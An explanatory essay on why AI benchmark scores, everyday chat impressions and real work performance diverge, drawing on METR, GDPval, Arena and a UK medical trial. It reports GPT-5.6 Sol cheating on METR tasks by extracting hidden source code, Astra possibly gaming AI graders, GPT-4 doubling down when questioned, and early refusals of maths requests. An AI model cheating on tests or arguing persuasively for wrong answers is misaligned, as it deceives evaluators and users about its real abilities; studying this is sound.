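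Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, looked for the same pattern in language models. He collected the scores of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, and treated each model as a person taking a set of tests. Then he used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted mix of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. The share it captures is:

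ρ₁ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)

Each λ measures the variation along one such mix, and λ₁ is the largest. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, short programs and expert science. For these models, λ₁ was 4.50 out of a total of about 5, so a single factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores, far more than in people.

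Much of this is due to progress over time. Newer models are generally better than older ones, so scores on any two tests tend to rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. Models that were good at maths compared with others of their date were usually good at coding too.

He also thinks this common factor has weakened. On four of the benchmarks, it explained 92% of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among the reasoning models after that. He reads this as a sign that models are becoming specialists, and argues that AI isn't heading towards AGI in the psychologists' sense.

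The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The last group has only four models, and Krakauer says he can't confirm the change statistically. Several of the tests were also close to saturation by then. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which lowers the correlations without any model having specialised. The common factor still explained 93% at the end of the period when all the models were pooled.

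After subtracting the common factor, he finds that competition maths and expert science are still positively correlated, as are school maths and short programs, while most other pairs become negatively correlated. Removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25, so his average of −0.24 is unsurprising. The two positive correlations are more interesting because they don't follow from the subtraction.

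All five benchmarks are also text tests with answers that are easy to mark, so they can't show whether skill at maths goes along with skill at fiction or at reading a diagram. Understanding AI raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as maths and code, and Krakauer's data don't rule this out.

A strong common factor doesn't mean that any single model is equally good at every task. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on maths, and 10, 20 and 30 on reading clocks. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, because both rise in equal steps from one model to the next, but all three models are far better at maths than at reading clocks. You can use correlations to choose between models, but not to predict whether the one you choose will be good at the next task.

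### Is the profile becoming more even?

AI systems have quickly improved in many areas where they used to be weak. The best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 by December. Nearly half of the 50 known quirks in the analysis reported by Nature had largely disappeared in newer models.

But the strong areas have improved as well. On the ten-ability checklist, GPT-5's scores were slightly more uneven than GPT-4's, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, up from 2.7. The spread grew because GPT-5 gained most in areas such as maths while its memory storage stayed at zero, even though the number of zeros fell from four to one. The checklist's cap of 10 points may hide further growth in the strong areas.

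Whether the gaps are shrinking therefore depends on what you measure. The number of tasks on which models fall below ordinary people has probably gone down, but the distance between a model's best and worst abilities may well have grown, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in the same year that a model miscounted a row of letters.

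## Why everyday chat gives a different impression from test scores

Most people judge AI by how a chatbot replies to everyday questions, such as ones about a rash or a cover letter. They never ask it to prove a theorem or count a row of letters, as a test might. Some differences between everyday use and tests lead people to underestimate AI systems, while others lead people to overestimate them.

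### A weaker model or a lower setting

The scores in the news are mostly for a company's best model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT for paying subscribers, so anyone who read about its scores and then opened a free account was using a different model. Someone who got poor answers there could fairly conclude that free ChatGPT was bad at the task, but not that AI in general was bad at it.

Subscribers also have a reason to avoid the top model. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's $200-a-month plan covers $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices developers pay, but only $2,460 worth of Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who wants the month's allowance to last will choose Opus for most things.

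A model's performance also depends on its effort setting, and a product that has to answer within seconds can't let the model reason for an hour. Fable 5.2 leads an index of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis at its "max" setting, but one step down, at "xhigh", it only ties with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The effect can be much larger. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored less than a third as high at low effort as at maximum effort.

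A higher effort setting doesn't always give a better result. Willison ran several models at each effort setting, asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's "xhigh" drawing to its "max" one. This is one person's preference, but it's a reason to try a cheaper setting before paying for the top one.

Published averages can also leave out some of the answers subscribers get. OpenAI compared Astra with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. That makes sense for measuring Fable, but a subscriber whose question goes to a fallback model still gets that model's answer.

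These differences lead casual users to underestimate the best systems. They can also lead people who have only read about the scores to expect too much of the product they have.

### What the user leaves out

A benchmark question normally contains everything needed to answer it, but everyday requests often leave out details the model needs. Someone who types "write to my landlord about the boiler" may not mention that this is the third letter, or that she wants a rent reduction. The model then writes a polite, general letter, and she concludes that it is bad at writing letters.

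OpenAI advises developers on this problem. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, for long tasks, OpenAI recommends spelling out the result the model should produce and which decisions need the user's input, because GPT-6.2 Astra may otherwise suggest a next step and wait. For an email to an outsider, OpenAI suggests telling the model that the reader probably knows less about the background than the user.

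Missing context usually leads people to underestimate a model. It can also lead them to overestimate it, when they can't tell that one more fact would have changed the answer. A medical trial in Britain shows how much can go wrong this way.

### The medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant.

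The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care for each and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

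The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares these results with what happened when people used the same models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
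| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well at choosing the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Even so, it named one less than about 48% of the time, so no group did well at this.

Performance dropped at two points in the exchange. On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone but only 69% in conversation with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in their answers roughly half as often as one appeared on the screen.

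Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had happened. In 16, participants gave only part of the necessary information in their first message, and in 7 of those they mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from the models' suggestions.

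The 95% overstates what the models could do for a patient, because they received the doctors' complete description of the case. A real patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. The scoring also favoured long lists, since one correct condition was enough and wrong ones weren't penalised. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so part of the fall from 69% to under 34.5% may reflect short lists rather than bad judgement. But a worried person has to settle on an answer. Participants' choice of the right level of care, which didn't depend on list length, didn't improve either.

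Users' lack of medical knowledge is only part of the explanation. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

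The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models were already old when Nature Medicine published it in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it's unclear whether people using them would do better. A model that asked good follow-up questions, as doctors do, could get much of the missing information. The trial is strong evidence that these failures happen, but finding out how often they happen with Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol would require repeating it with real people.

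Someone who saw only the participants' final answers would underestimate these models. The participants themselves could easily overestimate them, because they didn't see the doctors' answers, and a reassuring reply based on half the symptoms looks much like a correct one.

### Questions that don't show improvement

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of them OpenAI economists, used software to sort a large sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up only 4.2% of messages. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied.

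Many everyday requests leave little room for improvement. Someone who asked for a chicken marinade two years ago got a good answer and would get another one today. A model that has become far better at proofs will seem about the same to that person.

Blind votes show the same thing. On the website Arena, people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the site turns their votes into ratings. If model A has a rating of R_A and model B a rating of R_B, the expected share of votes for A is:

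P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese news site, shows the top ten models on the overall list within 26 points of each other in the last week of November 2026. By this formula, voters would prefer the first to the tenth only 54% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502, which is well within the margin of error. Yet on ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 scores far higher than every model that was out in March 2026, including Opus 4.6.

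Price also makes surprisingly little difference to Arena scores. Arena lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,506 points and $40 per million tokens, and GLM-5.3 Flash at 1,475 points and $0.21. The formula predicts that Fable 5 would win about 54% of the votes against GLM-5.3 Flash, which costs less than a hundredth as much.

People favor the higher-ranked model more often when they can see whether the result works. On Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, the top model would beat the thirtieth about 74% of the time, compared with 56% on the overall ranking. The rankings include different models, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that improvements are harder to notice in answers to everyday questions.

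Arena measures preference, so close votes don't prove that the answers are equally good. A voter who doesn't know the subject may prefer a well-written mistake. Either way, everyday chat leads people to underestimate recent progress. Some of them are still right not to pay for the top model. OpenAI reports that on LifeVal, its own test of challenging everyday tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost.

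### Fluent wording and the ELIZA effect

We often judge how much people know by how they talk. A colleague who explains the pension rules clearly and in detail has probably read them. This way of judging is less reliable with language models, because they can write just as smoothly when they are wrong.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, then estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated this likelihood. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

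The researchers then changed the wording to express more or less doubt, depending on the probability the model had given its answer. This brought people's confidence closer to the truth and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. So part of the problem is how products present answers, and companies could reduce it. The three models are old now, but newer ones write at least as fluently.

Fluency can also persuade people that a program has a mind. The *ELIZA effect*, named after the 1960s chatbot, is the tendency to treat a program as if it had human abilities. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with the program, even though she had watched him work on it for months. In the medical trial, one participant explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty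 confident".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls them "deeply flawed imitators" that prey on the ELIZA effect, according to R&D World. He is probably right that the effect makes people overrate a chatbot after a pleasant conversation, but the effect can't explain results that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as a proof that Lean accepts.

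People can also underrate a model because its tone has changed. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud* reports that some users were upset by GPT-5's colder tone when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and that OpenAI brought back older models for paying customers and promised to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". Some complaints were about ability, including a mistake in counting letters in "raspberry", but a user who misses a friendly tone may well describe the new model as stupid.

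### Guessing the next answer from the last one

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so people generalise. If it explains a tax form well, they trust it with the next form, and perhaps with a contract. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks by telling people whether one question had been answered correctly, then asking what they now expected on another.

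People's guesses about what models could do followed consistent patterns, but models' abilities often didn't match those guesses. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

A stronger model can do more harm than a weaker one if people overestimate its abilities. As an invented example, suppose a right answer is worth £1 and a wrong one costs £9, so that using a model makes money only if it's right more than 90% of the time. A weak model makes so many obvious mistakes that people use it only for the few things it does reliably. A stronger model impresses them, so they also give it questions that it gets right only 80% of the time, and they lose an average of £1 on each of those.

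People can expect too much of a model on other tasks after seeing it give a brilliant answer, or too little after seeing it make a silly mistake, such as miscounting the r's in "cranberry".

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and brief training in using it. On 18 tasks connected with developing and selling a new product, those with GPT-4 finished about 12% more tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

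The researchers designed another task that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. Consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential. To get the right answer, they had to notice details in interview notes that changed the meaning of the sales figures. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the training. The tasks looked equally suitable for AI, and the way GPT-4's answers were written didn't show which task it was likely to get wrong.

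GPT-4 is several generations old, so the experiment's results no longer show which tasks AI gets wrong. In a follow-up with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), people working alone with AI came up with product ideas as good as those of two-person teams without it. In another follow-up, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), when consultants questioned GPT-4 to check its work, it often argued harder for its conclusion. Asking a chatbot whether it's sure is therefore a poor way to check its answer.

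### Higher scores and unhappy users

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, seems to be a clear example of test scores diverging from people's impressions. OpenAI reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of long professional projects. It also scored 41% on a robotics test called Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%.

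Astra disappointed many experienced users. Every, a company that tests new models on its own coding, writing and design work, said nobody on its 30-person team loved Astra and no one who tried it switched back to it. The team called it a step back for writing and found that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. thezvi reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had "more work ahead" on making its models nice to work with.

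This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every's team is one small group whose members knew which model they were using and had formed their habits on other models. The other reactions come from people who chose to post them. One user found Astra "basically unusable" for maths because it refused his requests, until an update fixed this, so people who reviewed it in the first days may have judged a different version from the current one.

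Most of the praise came from people working on very hard problems. One said Astra had finished a maths project that he had spent two months on with Opus 5.5. Users disagreed even about Astra's writing, which another user found much clearer than that of the leading Claude models.

Blind votes on building web pages, reported by IT之家, show no clear change from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 1,764 points (±8), to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 1,761 (±14). Voters should have noticed if the new model were much worse at this work, but the votes cover only one of the tasks that people complained about.

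thezvi thinks that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader rewards, which may differ from what the user wanted. This would explain how scores could rise while the model became more annoying to use, but it's his interpretation, and nobody has tested it by changing the grader. We can be fairly confident that the higher scores didn't make Astra more useful to everyone. We don't know whether most users are worse off. To find out, researchers could give people's past requests to both versions and ask them to choose between the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

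### How to test a system on your own tasks

You can run a small version of that comparison yourself in an afternoon, and you'll learn more about how well these systems work for your own use than you would from any leaderboard.

1. Choose about ten tasks you have already done and can judge well, some routine and some difficult. Before you start, write down what a good result must contain and which mistakes would be serious.
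2. Note the product, the model, the effort setting and whether web search is on. If you can, try a second model or setting as well.
3. Make each request twice, in separate new chats. First type it as you normally would, then add the background, the intended reader and the result you want. If only the second version works, the problem was missing context.
4. Repeat the important tasks two or three times, because the answers can vary.
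5. Ask somebody to remove the names and mix the answers with your own earlier work before you grade them. Check facts against a source outside the chat, and don't count a long or confident explanation as evidence.
6. Add up the time you spent asking, checking and correcting, and compare it with the time the task takes without AI.

A system that fails on a quarter of your tasks still has about a 6% chance of getting ten out of ten, so even after a perfect result, it's worth continuing to check any work where a mistake would be serious. It's also worth repeating the test when the product's model changes.

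## Why passing a test differs from doing a job

A system that passes most tasks one at a time can still be bad at work that joins them together. An accountant closing a company's monthly books takes dozens of steps, and the final figures depend on all of them. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and no step affects another, the chance that they all succeed is:

P = pⁿ

At 95% per step, twenty steps all succeed only 36% of the time.

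| Success rate per step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the share of twenty-step jobs it completes correctly, even though the gain looks minor on a leaderboard.

Repeating a single task works the same way. A system that succeeds 80% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight independent tries (1 − 0.2⁸), but it has only a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight (0.8⁸).

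In practice, attempts at the same task are rarely independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Suppose it gets the inconsistent tasks right half the time, so its overall success rate is 50%. If attempts were independent, it would succeed eight times in a row on 0.4% of tasks. Instead, it does so on about 33%, because it always succeeds on a third of them. Retrying also helps much less than it would if attempts were independent. GPT-5 gets only about 67% of the tasks right at least once in eight tries, compared with 99.6% for independent attempts.

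The simple arithmetic also assumes that every mistake is final. If a check catches four out of five errors and the agent gets one more try at the step, a 95% success rate per step becomes 98.8%, and a twenty-step task succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%. Programming suits such repair, because a failing test reveals the fault and the agent can undo its last change. But an agent can't take back an email it has sent to the wrong client. A misunderstanding at the start is also hard to catch. If an agent wrongly assumes that a client wants figures before tax, every later step can fit that assumption and pass any check the agent writes for itself.

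### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, combines difficulty and reliability. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind can be written as:

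P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose H is 8 hours and β is 1. The agent then succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Many employers want reliability closer to 99% than to 50%, and the same curve would put the agent's 99% horizon at about five minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

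An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR's professionals came to each task with little background, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of an experienced employee.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to find its upper limit. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

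In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures have passed through two news outlets, so I would treat "about a week" as approximate.

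A time horizon can depend a lot on one decision by the testers, as it did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
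| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

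The first rule makes the most sense for predicting how Sol would do at a job, because a client who pays for working software doesn't want a program that only passes the tests. But the rule may understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR itself lists several ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. These are good reasons not to read hours on the chart as hours of office work, but they matter less for comparing models on the same tasks.

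### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and mechanical engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

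When GDPval came out, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI now uses a second version of GDPval internally, so newer scores aren't comparable with these.

A score of 83% doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could do 83% of anyone's job. Ties count in the model's favour, and each task comes with the necessary files and a full description of what to produce. The model delivers one piece of work and gets no feedback from the client. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to less than half their length, so that it had to work out some of the context.

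The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. The index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, architectural plans and small games, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

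The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the agents' attempts were of poor quality, over a third were incomplete, and about 18% included corrupt or empty files. (An attempt could have several faults.)

In the autumn of 2025, the best systems came close to matching professionals on GDPval but failed nearly all the freelance projects, although both are tests of paid work. GDPval's outputs are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides. The freelance projects are longer, and many need video, audio or 3D models that have to work together. The 2.5% result is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but the contrast between the two tests is a reason to be cautious about headlines that AI can do professional work.

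OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. In June 2026 the score for fully completing its tasks was 20.6%. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) repeats that figure. The two scores can't be compared, because the later one includes partial credit. An agent that does seven of the ten required parts of every task would score 70% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. Partial credit is useful to developers, who want to know how far an agent got, but someone who asks an agent to file an expense claim needs it to finish the task.

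| Test | What counts as success | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | An expert rates the output as good as a professional's, or better | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the project | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | The agent completes the whole task | 20.6% (June 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit | The agent completes parts of the task | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

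### Success on a company's own work

AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at work their own staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of tasks that its researchers' coding agents completed without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

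Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

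OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Better delegation would still be useful to OpenAI, but it would mean that the agents had improved less than the figures suggest.

These rates are far below what a time horizon of about a week would imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that benchmarks imply 80% horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

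Some of this gap comes from differences in the human times used to measure a task's length. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. Researchers also sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, or tools that don't work. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but he accepts that the size of the adjustment is uncertain. His benchmark horizons are also extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, so the multiples of 33 and 41 are less reliable than the success rates.

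"Without human intervention" is also a demanding standard, since few people would finish a day's task for a colleague without asking a question. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. An agent that fails more than half the time can evidently still be worth having if its user can spot the failures.

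### What happened to people's output

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

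Sixteen people is a small sample. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. The tools they used are also long out of date. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, and this kind of error may have persisted even if the slowdown has not.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the data were compatible with no effect in either group. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so the trial probably understated the benefit. METR concluded that its results were unreliable and began changing the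 study's design.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, checking whether the code ran would not have revealed the weakness in the agents' research.

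A larger study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

One likely explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 30% of a team's time, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the total time falls by 20%, and the team can release 25% more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 43% more. The study doesn't show that this explanation is correct. Some of the extra code may have been less useful, which would also fit the flat downloads.

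### What jobs contain and tests leave out

Unlike a test, a job has many unstated requirements. A code change can pass the tests in *SWE-bench Verified*, some of which are faulty, and still not satisfy the software's maintainers, who also want code that follows the project's conventions and that others can understand. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed. Maintainers also reject some human programmers' work, so this figure doesn't directly measure the gap between agents and people.

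Newer models don't automatically get better at working out what a user wants. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty with this. After six months, an employee has usually learned a good deal about what people want from overheard conversations and the boss's reaction to the last report. An agent's weights stay fixed, so it depends on somebody having written these things down.

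Lee points out that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, involve other people, and have goals that can change along the way. Suppose a manager asks an analyst for a report on why sales fell in Leeds. Two days later, the analyst discovers that the shop had changed how it records returns, so sales may not have fallen at all. It would be useful to ask whether the manager still wants the report, but doing so would count as a failure on a benchmark with a fixed answer.

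METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Agents designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

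Much skilled work also has no fixed end point, so someone has to decide whether another day on it is worthwhile. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to measure this using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised entry. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR calls the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement the *expenditure horizon*. The agent was better value than the person below that budget, but not above it. METR's estimates of the horizon ranged from zero to $3,300.

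Somebody also has to check the work, and the cost of checking, which a benchmark score doesn't include, can decide whether an agent is worth using. Suppose a task takes a person two hours at £40 an hour, so it costs £80. An agent does it for £5 and succeeds 80% of the time. If checking takes half an hour, and the person catches every failure and redoes it from scratch, the average cost is £5 + £20 + 0.2 × £80, or £41. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is £81, which is slightly more than the task costs without the agent.

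People can't easily skip checking work they are responsible for. An accountant who signs a company's accounts can lose her licence if they are wrong, and she can't pass that risk to an AI agent. She would have reason to read the agent's work before signing, even if it made fewer mistakes than she does.

### The case that organisations are the obstacle

Companies may be slow to use AI for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. After Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range, Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Companies may also need to change contracts, move data out of old systems, or get approval from lawyers who see only the risks.

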